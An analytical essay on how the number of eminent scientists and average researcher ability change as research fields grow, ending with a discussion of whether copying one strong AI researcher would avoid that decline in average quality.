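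He separately claimed that the number of first-rate results grows with the logarithm of total output. Wagner-Döbler (2001), in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, points out that this is not mathematically equivalent to any of the power rules. Each doubling of the total multiplies the elite by the same factor under a power rule, but adds the same number of people or results under a logarithmic rule, so the proportional increase shrinks as the elite grows.

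The square-root and logarithmic rules are easy to mix up. A review of Rescher's 2006 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews says that knowledge grows with the logarithm of information, then adds that doubling knowledge requires four times the information, which would follow from a square-root rule instead. Under a logarithmic rule, a field with 10,000 pieces of information would need 100 million to double its knowledge.

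The next table applies the rules to people. It starts each of them with 100 eminent scientists in a field of 10,000 and lets the field grow to 1,000,000:

| Rule | Eminent scientists in a field of 100,000 | In a field of 1,000,000 | Growth of the elite | Recruits for each extra eminent scientist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100-fold | 100 |
| Power of 3/4 | 562 | 3,162 | 32-fold | 320 |
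| Square root | 316 | 1,000 | 10-fold | 1,100 |
| Power of 1/4 | 178 | 316 | 3.2-fold | 4,600 |
| Logarithm | 125 | 150 | 1.5-fold | 19,800 |

The last column gives the average over the whole expansion. Under the logarithmic rule, a field would have to recruit nearly 20,000 people for each additional eminent scientist. But the figure of 1.5 depends on where the count begins. If a field has no eminent scientists until it reaches 1,000 members and then gains the same number with each tenfold expansion, its number of eminent scientists triples between 10,000 and 1,000,000 members.

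Wagner-Döbler's notes include one of Rescher's numerical examples, which compares 90 with a total of 2,286. The square root of 2,286 is 48 and its 3/4 power is 331, so 90 lies between these two levels. A power of 0.58 and a fixed share of 4 per cent would both match it, so this single count can't show how an elite grows with its field.

### Where the logarithm comes from

Owen Cotton-Barratt, in a post on setting research priorities, explains that Rescher worked backwards from the historical record, in which first-rate discoveries seemed to arrive at a steady rate while the resources for science grew exponentially. Suppose a field makes five first-rate discoveries a year and its resources double every 15 years. Each doubling then brings another 75 discoveries, however large the field already is, so the total number of discoveries grows logarithmically with resources.

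Rescher's explanation was that scientists need ever more powerful instruments to find anything new. Cotton-Barratt offers a more general explanation, in which a field has many separate problems of widely varying difficulty and scientists solve the easiest first. For example, a field might have one problem that takes one scientist-year, one that takes two, one that takes four, and so on. The first ten problems together take 1,023 scientist-years and the eleventh takes another 1,024, so each new solution takes about as much work as all the earlier ones combined.

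If "eminent" means having solved one of the problems, the number of eminent scientists in this example would grow far more slowly than the field even if every scientist were equally able. Slow growth in discoveries is therefore not enough to show talent dilution.

### American physicists from 1963 to 1975

Stephen Cole and G. S. Meyer tested Price's claim on a period when physics departments first hired many more people and then many fewer. In *Little science, big science revisited*, they counted the new assistant professors appointed each year from 1963 to 1975 in American departments that granted doctorates. They then measured the proportion of each year's recruits whose published work was cited within three years of their appointment.

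If the number of eminent scientists grows only as the square root of a field's size, N, a recruit's chance of joining the elite should fall in proportion to 1/√N. If physics had grown by half over the period, a share of 50 per cent at the start would have dropped to 41 per cent. Cole and Meyer found that the share stayed roughly constant. They concluded that the number of physicists able to contribute to the advance of knowledge is proportional to the number who enter the field.

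According to the article, as quoted by Nintil, Cole and Meyer used only work published in *Physical Review* and *Physical Review Letters*. Both were leading journals that had existed for the whole period, and adding newer journals would have raised the citation counts of later recruits. Of the assistant professors hired between 1963 and 1965, 376 (45 per cent) received no citations over 11 years. Another 212 (25 per cent) had five or more citations to their work from at least one of the four periods the study compared.

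These percentages imply that about 840 physicists were hired in those three years and that 55 per cent of them had their work cited at some point. Price had a much smaller group in mind. The square root of 840 is 29, or 3.5 per cent of those hired, so the study could have missed a change among the very best. Suppose a field grows from 1,000 scientists to 4,000, and 55 per cent have their work cited both before and after. The number of eminent scientists could still grow from 32 to 63, as square-root growth predicts. The recruits would then be as likely as their predecessors to be cited but only a third as likely to become eminent.

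Cole and Meyer's physicists were also a selected group, since research departments had chosen them over other candidates. Nintil suggests two explanations for the constant share. Physics may still have had plenty of able people to hire, or departments may have been unable to tell the good candidates from the best, so hiring fewer people did not improve the average recruit. Under either explanation, the expansion of the early 1960s did not fill physics departments with people who contributed nothing. The study does not show whether a much larger expansion would have, or whether the supply of outstanding physicists grew as fast as the field.

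### Mathematicians and physicists of the nineteenth century

Wagner-Döbler instead compared the number of first-rate contributors to nineteenth-century mathematics and physics with the total number of people working in each field. For the physicists, he used an index to the *Catalogue of Scientific Papers*, a list of the century's journal articles. The index omits people who published only books, but he thought they were too few to matter. He probably took the first-rate names from R. M. Gascoigne's historical catalogue of scientists, which he also cites.

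In both subjects, the number of first-rate contributors grew more slowly than the total. A square root fitted the early phase of each better, and a logarithm fitted the later phase better. Suppose a field grows from 100 people to 400 and its elite doubles from 10 to 20. If the elite kept growing as the square root of the field, it would reach 40 when the field reached 1,600. If it instead grew logarithmically from then on, adding ten people with each fourfold expansion, it would reach only 30.

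Cotton-Barratt regards this as some support for his model, though he expects the model to fail at the very start of a field, when returns may be higher. He doubts that the number of first-rate contributors is a good measure of a field's progress, but this matters less for testing Price's claim, which is about the number of people.

Wagner-Döbler found that, despite the long-run pattern, the relation between growth in manpower and growth in first-rate contributors fluctuated strongly. He took this as a sign that science advances in cycles. A study of a decade or so, like Cole and Meyer's, might therefore cover an unusually good or bad phase in a field.

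Mathematics and physics slowed in similar ways, which Rescher's explanation does not easily account for. Physicists may need larger and larger instruments, but a nineteenth-century mathematician needed little more than pen, paper and a library. A slowdown in both subjects fits better with the idea that people solve the easier problems first. It would also fit if historians name only a limited number of people in every subject.

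The number of new formulas, theorems and axioms in mathematics grew at least as fast as the effort that went into it, which Wagner-Döbler described as scientific "mass production". So by this count the average mathematician did not become less productive, even though the proportion counted as first-rate fell.

### Important articles in economics

Hans Werner Holub, Gottlieb Tappeiner and Veronika Eberharter counted publications instead of people in *The Iron Law of Important Articles* (1991), a study of economics. Their approach is closer to Rescher's 1978 wording about important production than to Price's claim about good scientists. Holler (1993) reviewed the study in the *European Journal of Political Economy*.

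The numbers of important articles and eminent authors can grow at different rates. Suppose ten economists each write one important article in a small field. The field then quadruples, and it has 20 important articles, each by two economists who wrote none of the others. The number of important articles has grown as the square root of the field, while the number of economists who have written one has grown from 10 to 40, in step with the field. If a few people had written most of the new articles instead, the number of eminent authors would have grown more slowly than the number of articles. A count of articles can therefore test Price's claim only if it also records who wrote them.

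### Honours with a fixed number of places

Cole and Meyer's results and Wagner-Döbler's may both be correct. Rescher's ladder predicts that a group with a low entry standard grows almost as fast as the field, while a first-rate group grows much more slowly. But the way people compile lists of first-rate scientists could also produce this contrast.

Prizes are the simplest case. At most three people can share the Nobel prize in physics each year, so there can be no more than 90 new laureates in 30 years. That is 0.9 per cent of a field of 10,000 and 0.009 per cent of a field of 1,000,000. The number of prizewinners doesn't grow, even if the number of people who deserve the prize rises a hundredfold. Merton noted that other awards only partly compensate people in "the 41st chair", who deserve the prize but don't win it, because those awards carry less prestige.

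Academies can add seats, and funders can create new prizes. If an academy grew tenfold, from 100 members to 1,000, while its field grew a hundredfold, it would match the square-root claim exactly, but the match would show only how many members the academy had decided to admit.

A history book can produce Rescher's logarithm in a similar way. Suppose a historian gives every decade the same number of pages and names 20 scientists in each, while the field doubles every decade:

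| Decade | Scientists in the field | Names in the book so far |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 20 |
| Second | 2,000 | 40 |
| Third | 4,000 | 60 |
| Fourth | 8,000 | 80 |

Each doubling of the field adds 20 names, so the number of names grows with the logarithm of the field. This would happen regardless of how many scientists did first-rate work in each decade. The early years might look different, because a historian can include every notable person while the field is small but has to be more selective later. This could partly explain the change from square-root to logarithmic growth that Wagner-Döbler found, though his data may also reflect a real slowdown.

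Defining eminent scientists as the most cited 1 per cent of authors has the opposite fault. A fixed threshold, such as 100 citations, is easier to reach in a larger field with longer reference lists, because there are more papers and each cites more work.

Rescher preferred to measure a finding's importance by how much space it would take up in a well-organised account of its subject, and he used citations as an approximation. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that frequent use is a poor sign of importance. The only tool for a rare job may matter more than an easily replaced tool that people use every day. Authors also cite work at length to attack it. If Rescher answers that only an ideal account of the subject counts, somebody has to decide what belongs in it, and no data could prove that choice wrong.

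### Larger fields or more fields

Like Price's law, the growth claim depends on where one field ends and another begins. Suppose science consists of ten fields with 10,000 scientists each, and each field has 100 eminent ones, or 1,000 in total. Science then grows to 400,000 scientists. If every field quadruples, the square-root claim gives each one 200 eminent scientists, or 2,000 in total. If the ten fields stay the same size and 30 more like them form, the total is 4,000.

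The number of eminent scientists could therefore keep pace with the growth of science as a whole even if, within each field, it grew only as the square root of the field's size. Wagner-Döbler's finding that elites grow faster in the early phases of a subject is consistent with this. But a new field, such as one that separates from physics, may get its own prizes, journals and textbooks, which would raise the number of eminent people even if nobody's work had improved.

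### What a fair test would require

A fair test needs a standard that means the same thing in small and large fields and that any number of people can meet. For example, specialists could judge whether each scientist in a random sample produced at least one result that others still depended on 20 years later. The samples would come from fields of different sizes, or from one field at different dates. The test would have to hide names and prizes from the specialists and allow every scientist the same number of years to produce the result and have others use it.

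The samples would have to be large if the standard were high. Suppose 1 per cent of scientists in a field of 10,000 qualify. If the field grew to 40,000, only 0.5 per cent would qualify under the square-root claim. Samples of 1,000 would then contain about ten and five qualifying scientists, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. Samples of 10,000 would contain about 100 and 50, a clear difference, but few specialists would agree to read that much. If the standard were easier and 10 per cent of the original field met it, samples of 1,000 would be enough.

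Using several standards would also test Rescher's ladder. If he was right, the share of scientists who qualify should fall only slightly at the easiest standard as a field grows, and much more at the hardest. If talent and opportunity grow in proportion to the field, the share should stay constant at each standard.

Comparing countries in the same year would avoid having to judge work from different periods. If the square-root claim applies to countries, a country with four times as many physicists as another should have only twice as many above a worldwide standard of eminence. But money and migration would complicate the comparison, because able scientists often move to countries with better laboratories.

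Such a test would still measure achievements, which depend on the problems available as well as on scientists' ability. If later scientists met the standard less often, they might be less able, or they might face harder problems. To separate these explanations, researchers would need a measure of ability that doesn't depend on what scientists discovered.

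## Does the average researcher get worse as a field expands?

The average American researcher has probably become less able since 1960, because research now recruits from a larger share of the population. Expansion lowers average ability only if employers hire roughly in order of ability and the field grows faster than the pool of possible recruits. Even then, lower ability may explain only part of a fall in output per researcher.

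### Hiring from the top of a fixed pool

Suppose a million people could become researchers. Their talent, z, follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone with talent z produces e^z units of research a year. Each extra standard deviation of talent multiplies output by about 2.7. A person of average talent produces one unit a year, but the average output of the whole pool is 1.65 units, because the most talented people produce so much more.

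If a field hires the most talented fraction q of the pool, its average output per person is

e^(1/2) × Φ(1 − c) / q

Here c is the talent of the least able person hired, and Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x. For the top 1 per cent, c is 2.33 and the average is 15.2 units. If the field grows tenfold and takes the top 10 per cent, c drops to 1.28 and the average to 6.4. The 90,000 recruits average 5.4 units each, about a third as much as the first 10,000 people. The total still grows from 152,000 units to 642,000, about 4.2 times as much.

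If employers ignore talent, the average stays at 1.65 and total output rises tenfold. But the 100,000 researchers produce only 165,000 units, barely more than the 10,000 most talented people would.

Real employers are somewhere in between. Suppose they rank candidates by a score, such as an exam mark, that has a correlation of 0.5 with talent. Φ(0.5 − c) then replaces Φ(1 − c) in the formula. The last two columns below give the number of people with z above 3, who each produce at least 20 units. The pool has 1,350 such people.

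| How employers hire | Average in a field of 10,000 | Average in a field of 100,000 | Growth in total output | People above z = 3 in a field of 10,000 | People above z = 3 in a field of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictly by talent | 15.2 | 6.4 | 4.2-fold | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| By a score with correlation 0.5 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 6.4-fold | 290 | 890 |
| At random | 1.65 | 1.65 | 10-fold | 14 | 135 |

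Under perfect sorting, the number of people above this very high bar does not rise, because the field had already hired all of them when it was small. Under random hiring, the number rises in proportion to the field's size. With a correlation of 0.5, it roughly triples, which is close to the square root of ten (3.2). Imperfect hiring can therefore produce something like Price's square-root growth, but only over part of the range. Another tenfold expansion would hire everyone in the pool and raise the number from 890 to 1,350, a factor of 1.5.

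### A growing population

The pool of potential researchers grows with the population. If the population and the field both double, there are twice as many people at every level of talent, and the average researcher is as able as before. Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?* makes this argument against dilution. It estimates that the ancient Greek world had about a thousandth as many scientists as the modern West, and argues that population growth since then should have produced proportionately more geniuses.

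The argument applies only to the part of a field's growth that comes from a larger population. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) found that the number of American researchers rose about sixfold between 1960 and 2017. Some of this came from a larger workforce, but the share of workers who were researchers also rose, from 0.6 to 1.4 per cent, and only this second change could have lowered the average talent of researchers.

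### Talent that employers miss

Many able people never become candidates for a research job. Bell, Chetty and colleagues linked patent records to tax records for 1.2 million inventors in *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2019). Children of the richest 1 per cent of parents were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-median incomes. A gap remained between children with similar mathematics scores.

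Agarwal and Gaule's *Invisible Geniuses* (2020) followed people whose talent had been measured when they competed as teenagers in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Contestants from poor countries later published about a third fewer mathematics papers than contestants from rich countries with the same score.

Women are a much larger group. Among employed white American graduates, 10.3 per cent of men and 2.6 per cent of women were researchers in 1960, according to the data Ekerdt and Wu (2026) used for a revised version of their study. By 2021, the figures were 7.1 and 3.2 per cent. Part of the gap may reflect what people wanted to do, so it does not directly measure missed talent.

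A field that has missed talented people can grow without its average researcher getting worse. Suppose it has hired only men, who make up half of the pool, and its 10,000 members are the most talented 2 per cent of those men. They average 12.0 units each. If the field starts hiring women by the same standard, it can double in size with no change in the average. If it instead keeps 10,000 posts and fills them with the most talented men and women, the average rises to 15.2.

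Employers also overlook people who are already scientists. In *Measuring Science*, Hager, Schwarz and Waldinger studied the introduction of the first citation database. For technical reasons it covered only certain journals and years, so other departments could see some of a scientist's citations but not the rest. Highly cited scientists became more likely to work in highly ranked departments, and the visible citations predicted these matches better than the hidden ones. Before the database, departments had evidently known too little about scientists who worked far away or on unfamiliar subjects.

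Selection continues after researchers are hired. *Publish or Perish* (2023), a study of 5.6 million biomedical articles, found that abler authors have longer publishing careers. A field that hires too generously may therefore lose many of its weaker members within a few years, which would partly restore its average. Selection before hiring could also explain why Cole and Meyer found no decline among newly hired physicists.

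### Pay and the choice of career

Whether recruits are worse than existing researchers also depends on where they would otherwise work. Suppose half of the 10,000 most talented people in the pool work in banking and the other half work in research. If the bankers all move into research, the field doubles in size and its average stays at 15.2 units. If the field instead doubles by hiring people from outside the top 10,000, the average falls.

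Shu's *Selection, Structural Transformation, and the Cost Disease of Services* found that Americans who left manufacturing for professional services earned more than the people already working there, while those who left for education, health or public services earned less. This shows that newcomers to a growing sector are not always worse than the incumbents, though the study was not about researchers and pay is only a rough guide to ability.

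Ekerdt and Wu made a similar comparison for research, using American graduates who moved into or out of research between 2013 and 2015. These movers earned about 6 per cent less than the researchers who stayed, but about 17 per cent more than the graduates who stayed in other jobs. If pay follows ability, people on the borderline of a research career are slightly less able than the typical researcher and clearly more able than the typical graduate in other work. A modest expansion that drew on such people would lower the average ability of researchers only a little.

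Higher pay could attract better researchers. Nintil suggests matching the salaries of technology companies and hedge funds, and calculates that $5 billion a year would pay 10,000 top scientists $500,000 each. This would raise average ability only if the money attracted people who would otherwise have chosen other careers.

Denmark expanded its doctoral programmes after a policy change in 2002. The average IQ of new doctoral students fell substantially as their number rose, according to a study by Akcigit, Pearce and Prato that Ekerdt and Wu cite.

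### How far has average ability fallen?

Ekerdt and Wu estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by 52.6 per cent between 1960 and 2021. Their earlier draft put the fall up to 2017 at 49 per cent. The *American Economic Review*, a leading economics journal, lists the study among its forthcoming articles.

They attribute almost all of the fall to the growth of universities. In their data, graduates rose from about 10 per cent of American workers in 1960 to about 39 per cent in 2021. The share of graduates who became researchers went down, which would have raised the average slightly on its own, but graduates had become a much less selective group.

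The bell-curve model gives a similar figure. Average output falls by half, from 6.4 units to 3.2, when a field goes from taking the top 10 per cent of the pool to taking the top 39 per cent. The match is partly luck, because the example assumes a spread of talent, while Ekerdt and Wu estimated the spread from pay.

Their method relies on the idea that pay differs more within a group when the group takes in people of lower ability. Pay became more unequal among both researchers and other graduates after 1960. They combined this trend with the comparison of movers and stayers to work out how much talent varies across the population, and therefore how much the average fell.

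Pay can become more unequal for other reasons, such as a few companies starting to offer very high salaries. Inequality also rose among workers without degrees, though by less. Ekerdt and Wu checked whether the trend arose because older researchers profit from past inventions while younger ones struggle to make new ones. The trend was about as strong among researchers aged 35 and under, so ageing does not explain it. The estimate still depends heavily on how much of the rise in inequality comes from changes in who gets hired.

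The figure also reflects only a change in selection, because Ekerdt and Wu hold the distribution of talent in the population constant. If better schools or nutrition made everyone more capable after 1960, the average researcher of 2021 might be as capable as the average researcher of 1960, despite ranking lower in the population.

They also have evidence that does not use pay, from two large surveys of young Americans, begun in 1979 and 1997, whose participants took the same military aptitude test. Those who became scientists or engineers had lower and more varied scores in the later survey, while everyone else's scores showed no such change.

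Ekerdt and Wu also grouped inventors by the decade of their first patent and counted citations to the patents from their first ten years. After adjusting for the year of the patent, inventors who started in the 2010s had about 43 per cent fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s. Ekerdt and Wu warn that later inventors may have had less experience, or more to learn before they could contribute.

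Immigration offset part of the decline. The share of American workers born abroad rose from about 6 per cent in 1970 to 18 per cent in 2021. Ekerdt and Wu estimate that researchers' average ability has fallen by 37.6 per cent since 1970 if immigrants and other workers are equally able on average, and by 31.7 per cent if differences between the two groups in pay and in the choice of research careers reflect ability. They consider the second assumption implausible because it would place the average immigrant at the 95th percentile of research ability among people born in the United States.

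### The fall in output per researcher

Output per researcher has fallen by much more than half. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats the growth rate of an industry or an economy as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. The density of computer chips has doubled about every two years, but keeping up this pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Each researcher therefore contributed about an eighteenth as much to the growth rate.

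Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in every industry they examined. According to Slate Star Codex, crop research increased between 6-fold and 24-fold, depending on the measure, while soybean yields kept growing at about 1 per cent a year.

To allow for differences in quality, they counted researchers by dividing research spending by the average wage of men with degrees, reasoning that better researchers are paid more. Ekerdt and Wu object that this cancels out changes in average quality. Suppose 100 researchers with one unit of ability each earn $100,000 a year. Spending is $10 million, and dividing it by the average wage gives 100. Later there are 300 researchers with half a unit each, who earn $50,000. Spending is now $15 million and the method gives 300, although total ability has risen only to 150. The method counts all 300 as if they were as able as the original 100, so it makes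 research look less productive than it is.

The United States had about six times as many researchers in 2017 as in 1960, but its economy grew at roughly the same rate, so each researcher contributed about a sixth as much to growth. If the average researcher's ability halved over that period, dilution would account for a factor of two, leaving a threefold fall. The same correction would leave a ninefold fall for computer chips.

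Dilution stops once the share of workers in research stops rising, but the other causes can continue. Ekerdt and Wu calculate that separating dilution from those causes makes the predicted long-run growth rate of income per person 1.85 times as high, which adds half a percentage point a year in one standard model.

### Harder problems, repeated work and unread papers

Three other causes can lower output per head even when every researcher is equally able. The best known, which Cotton-Barratt models, is that people solve the easier problems first. Slate Star Codex compares the discovery of two chemical elements. In the seventeenth century, one man discovered phosphorus in his own urine. Discovering element 117 required a rare isotope made in Tennessee, a particle accelerator in Russia to bombard it, and a worldwide team to find traces of a few atoms that lasted milliseconds.

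Researchers also have more to learn before they can start. *Scientific stagnation* summarises work by the economist Benjamin Jones, who calls this the burden of knowledge. Great scientists and inventors typically began active research at 23 at the start of the twentieth century and at 31 by its end. They did not make up for the later start by being more productive after middle age. Inventors also now work in larger teams and switch between technologies less often, as one would expect if each can master only a narrower subject.

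Duplication is a separate cause. Suppose a problem has ten promising approaches and each team independently picks one at random. Ten teams will try 6.5 different approaches on average, or 0.65 per team. Twenty teams will try 8.8, or 0.44 per team. The second ten teams may be just as good as the first, but most of them repeat another team's approach. Economists often describe such losses with a parallel exponent, λ, by assuming that n equal researchers make progress n^λ times as fast as one. Without losses, λ is 1.

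Finally, a large field may publish more than its members can read. Chu and Evans argued this in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), which analysed 90 million papers in 241 subjects and compared years when a field published few papers with years when it published many. In electrical engineering, the most cited 1 per cent of papers received 8.6 per cent of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7 per cent when it published about 100,000.

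In large fields, the list of most cited papers also changed less from year to year, and new papers were less likely to join it. Chu and Evans concluded that readers who cannot keep up fall back on well-known work, so good new ideas struggle to get attention. In *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades*, an immunologist with fifty years in the field found this convincing and added that the number of papers in most disciplines had grown about 16-fold over that time.

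Citations alone cannot show that readers are missing good ideas. If a field expands by hiring weaker researchers, their papers will also attract few citations, and the established papers will remain the most cited. The same would happen if most of the important discoveries had already been made.

### Four causes of the same decline

Suppose a field grows from 1,000 researchers to 4,000 and its total output only doubles, so output per head halves. Any one of the four causes could be responsible:

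- The 3,000 recruits are a third as productive as the original members.
- Everyone is equally able, but half of the work repeats what somebody else is doing.
- Each discovery now takes twice as much work as before.
- Researchers make as many discoveries per head as ever, but others notice and use only half of them.

The figures for staff and output are identical in all four cases, so they cannot show which cause was at work. It would help to know what happens when the field stops growing or shrinks. The next table assumes a constant population and, in the last column, that the people who leave are a random half of the field:

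| Cause | What output per head depends on | If the field stops growing | If a random half leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talent dilution | How far down the ranking the field has hired | Stays level | Stays level |
| Duplication | How many people work at the same time | Stays level | Rises |
| Harder ideas | How much people have already discovered | Keeps falling | Falls more slowly |
| Limited attention | How many papers appear each year | Stays level | Rises |

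This is hard to test because fields rarely shrink at random. Population growth can also help separate dilution from duplication. If a country and its research workforce both double, the average researcher is as able as before, but twice as many people may be working on the same problems. Ekerdt and Wu used pay for a similar purpose, since duplication alone gives no reason to expect researchers' pay to become more unequal.

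The four causes above are not the only ones, and several may operate at once. Slate Star Codex describes a conference where some participants blamed the academic system, with its long temporary posts and constant grant applications. Such burdens could halve researchers' output even if they were as able as their predecessors. Myers and Tham point to evidence that some researchers are denied resources for reasons probably unrelated to their productivity.

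Differences in training can also look like differences in talent. *Will The University Endowment Tax Slow Scientific Progress?* (Angrist, Diederichs and Ellison, 2026) found that among people with economics doctorates from American universities, graduates of the top eight schools published 60 to 75 per cent more, weighted by impact, than comparable graduates of other schools. If a field whose members all trained at top schools doubled in size by hiring equally able people who trained elsewhere, its output per head would fall by about a fifth.

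Even the size of the decline depends on how one measures output. Bloom and colleagues compare the number of researchers with percentage growth. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions that benchmark. Michael Webb, one of Bloom's co-authors, argued at the same conference that it makes sense to measure discoveries in percentages, because a new material that makes transistors 5 per cent smaller helps by the same percentage whether a chip holds a hundred of them or a million.

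The size of the fall in the average researcher's contribution depends on whether productivity growth is measured in percentages or as an absolute gain. In Benjamin Jones's figures for the twentieth century, the number of Americans in research and similar work rose about 19-fold, while the productivity of the economy rose about sixfold at a steady percentage rate. Each researcher's contribution therefore fell to a nineteenth (5 per cent) of its earlier level when measured in percentages, and to six nineteenths (32 per cent) when measured by the absolute gain.

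## Would copying one strong AI researcher avoid the decline in average quality?

Copying one strong AI researcher would avoid the fall in average ability that can come with hiring, because every copy is as able as the original. Total output might still grow more slowly than the number of copies. Some scientists are productive partly because of luck and a large laboratory, which copying the researcher would not reproduce. The copies would also share the original's weaknesses.

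The argument for copying has four premises:

1. When a field hires more people, the recruits are on average less able than the people it already has.
2. A copy of an AI researcher is as able as the original.
3. A researcher's output follows from ability.
4. The owner can find a strong researcher to copy.

If all four are true, total quality-weighted research effort rises in proportion to the number of copies. "Quality-weighted" means that someone who is twice as productive as the average researcher counts as two people.

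The second premise is the safest. A copy is the same software, so it has the same ability if it gets as much computing power. It also starts with everything the original has learned, so it needs none of the long training that delays human scientists.

Several mathematical models of AI progress assume the conclusion of this argument. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains that they set total AI labour equal to the computing power devoted to research multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If a company can run 1,000 AI researchers and then makes the software twice as efficient, it can run 2,000 on the same computers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the same formula for the case in which AI does all the research.

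Ord calls the result a "labour explosion", because the 2,000 researchers are no more intelligent than the 1,000 were. He regards it as a lower bound on what might happen, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) distinguishes greater efficiency from greater capability. Greater efficiency produces more research only on tasks that AI can already do, so extra copies of a researcher who can't do part of the job don't substitute for one who can. Greater capability extends the range of tasks AI can do. In Tadepalli's model, AI progress can keep accelerating with computing power and human labour fixed only if efficiency and capability both improve fast enough.

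### Ava and her copies

The copying argument came up in a discussion of *Rebooting the singularity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post introduces a paper by Kirk-Giannini (2025), a philosopher at Rutgers University, and Tom Davidson of Forethought Research. They defend the singularity hypothesis, which holds that technology will advance rapidly once AI systems can contribute to AI research. By default, they assume that the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for software efficiency.

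One reader objected that two AI systems running in parallel are not like two new colleagues, because human researchers bring their own ideas, training and backgrounds, while every AI copy is "an identical clone". The reader added that a chatbot's answers don't become twice as good when it has twice as long to think.

One of the paper's authors replied that the accuracy of a single answer was the wrong comparison, because copies would work on many tasks at once. The author imagined a leading AI laboratory that could either make n copies of a talented engineer called Ava or hire n more engineers. The copies would start without any new ideas or training, but they could retrain and think of new ideas, as engineers do. Hiring, however, would draw on a fixed pool of talent, so the more engineers the laboratory hired, the further their average ability would fall below Ava's. The author was therefore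 confident that research effort would grow roughly in proportion to the number of copies, though this was not true by definition.

The reader accepted that a couple of extra Avas would produce a roughly proportional gain, but expected diminishing returns after that. In a large company staffed only by Avas, nobody would notice her blind spots and biases, which would make the company brittle. The reader also thought that science usually advances through collaboration and fierce disagreement, and rarely through a single genius.

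They therefore agree about small numbers of copies and about Ava's ability, but disagree about how long a group of identical people can keep finding different things to do.

### Growing tenfold by hiring or by copying

The bell-curve model of hiring, in which each standard deviation of talent multiplies output by about 2.7, can also measure the advantage of copying. If a field in the model grows from the most talented 10,000 of a million people to the most talented 100,000, its output rises only 4.2-fold.

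The table compares this with three ways of adding 90,000 copies instead. In the last column, the field ranks people by a score that correlates with talent at 0.5.

| How the field adds 90,000 researchers | Growth in output, ranking by talent | Growth in output, ranking by score |
|---|---|---|
| Hire the next 90,000 people | 4.2-fold | 6.4-fold |
| Make nine copies of every member | 10-fold | 10-fold |
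| Make 900 copies of each of the top 100 | 33-fold | 18-fold |
| Make 90,000 copies of the top person | 70-fold | 26-fold |

Making a field ten times larger by copying every member equally leaves average quality unchanged, so output rises exactly tenfold. Output rises further only if better researchers are chosen for copying, and this extra gain is much smaller when people know only roughly who is best.

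Making 90,000 copies of even the least talented of the field's first 10,000 researchers would produce more research than hiring another 90,000 people. That researcher produces about 10 units of research a year, while the new hires would average 5.4.

But the first premise does not always hold. If population growth or a supply of overlooked talent makes the recruits as good as the existing members, hiring also raises output tenfold, and making nine copies of every member has no advantage over it. All these figures assume that nobody repeats anyone else's work.

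### What a copy leaves behind

In the Q model of Sinatra and colleagues, a paper's impact is the scientist's personal factor multiplied by luck. A copy would have the same personal factor, but the luck of each new paper would be random. If a scientist is famous for one very lucky paper, most of the copies' papers will have less impact than that one.

Many copies would still produce some very successful papers. Under the model's estimate of luck, the best of 100 papers by equally able authors has about 11 times as many citations as the typical one. A hundred copies writing one paper each could therefore expect one to be cited that much, if they worked on different problems and their luck was independent.

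A scientist's position is harder to copy than their ability. If a laboratory head publishes many papers because ten junior researchers work for them, a hundred copies of the head would need 1,000 junior researchers for each copy to match that output. And if a scientist produces fifty times as much as an ordinary one because they have five times the ability and ten times the resources, each copy with ordinary resources would be only five times as productive.

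Copying a prizewinner does not create more prizes or give readers more time. If readers have time for only 20 papers a month, a thousand equally good authors have to compete for those places. These limits matter less to a company that copies AI researchers to improve its own software, because it can use a discovery that nobody outside has cited. But it still needs someone to find the useful results among everything the copies produce.

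### Choosing the original

A scientist chosen for an outstanding record has usually been both able and lucky. Copies share only the ability, so on average their records will be worse than the original's. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

The size of the drop depends on the length of the record, because luck averages out over many papers. With the Q model's variances of 0.21 for the personal factor and 0.93 for the luck of a single paper, the share of a scientist's lead that is likely to be personal after n papers is

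0.21 / (0.21 + 0.93/n)

This share applies to the logarithm of the lead. The table shows what to expect from scientists whose papers typically receive three times the normal number of citations:

| Papers in the record | Share of the lead that is personal | Best estimate of the personal factor, compared with normal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 1.2 times |
| 10 | 69% | 2.1 times |
| 30 | 87% | 2.6 times |
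| 100 | 96% | 2.9 times |

Someone who copied the author of a single successful paper would be disappointed. Few human scientists have published 100 papers, and many are close to retirement by the time they do.

An AI researcher is much easier to assess than a human one. Its owner can run it on 100 separate projects at the same time before deciding whether to copy it, so gathering a long record need not take a career. The owner can also repeat a project from the same starting point to see how much the results vary by chance.

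More tests reduce the role of luck, but they can't correct for measuring the wrong thing. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives the example of RE-Bench, a set of research tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. These tasks are small and isolated, such as adjusting an old language model, while real projects can involve millions of lines of code, vague goals and a lot of coordination between people. If the correlation between success on the tests and success in research is only 0.5, more tests will not raise it. The top scorer in the pool of a million people would then produce about 16 units a year on average, compared with about 116 for the best person.

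In practice an AI laboratory has far fewer than a million models to choose from. This limits how good the best one is likely to be, but the model the laboratory picks is also less likely to be simply the luckiest.

### Blind spots and uneven strengths

Ava's blind spots would matter most when her copies check one another's work. Suppose she misses 10 per cent of the faults in a design, always of the same kinds. A thousand copies would miss them too. Two weaker engineers who each independently miss 20 per cent of the faults would together miss only 4 per cent.

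The copies might become different from one another if they read different things and worked on different projects, as the reply about retraining suggests. That would help with gaps in Ava's knowledge, but it is less clear that it would help with a habit of thought that all the copies bring to whatever they read.

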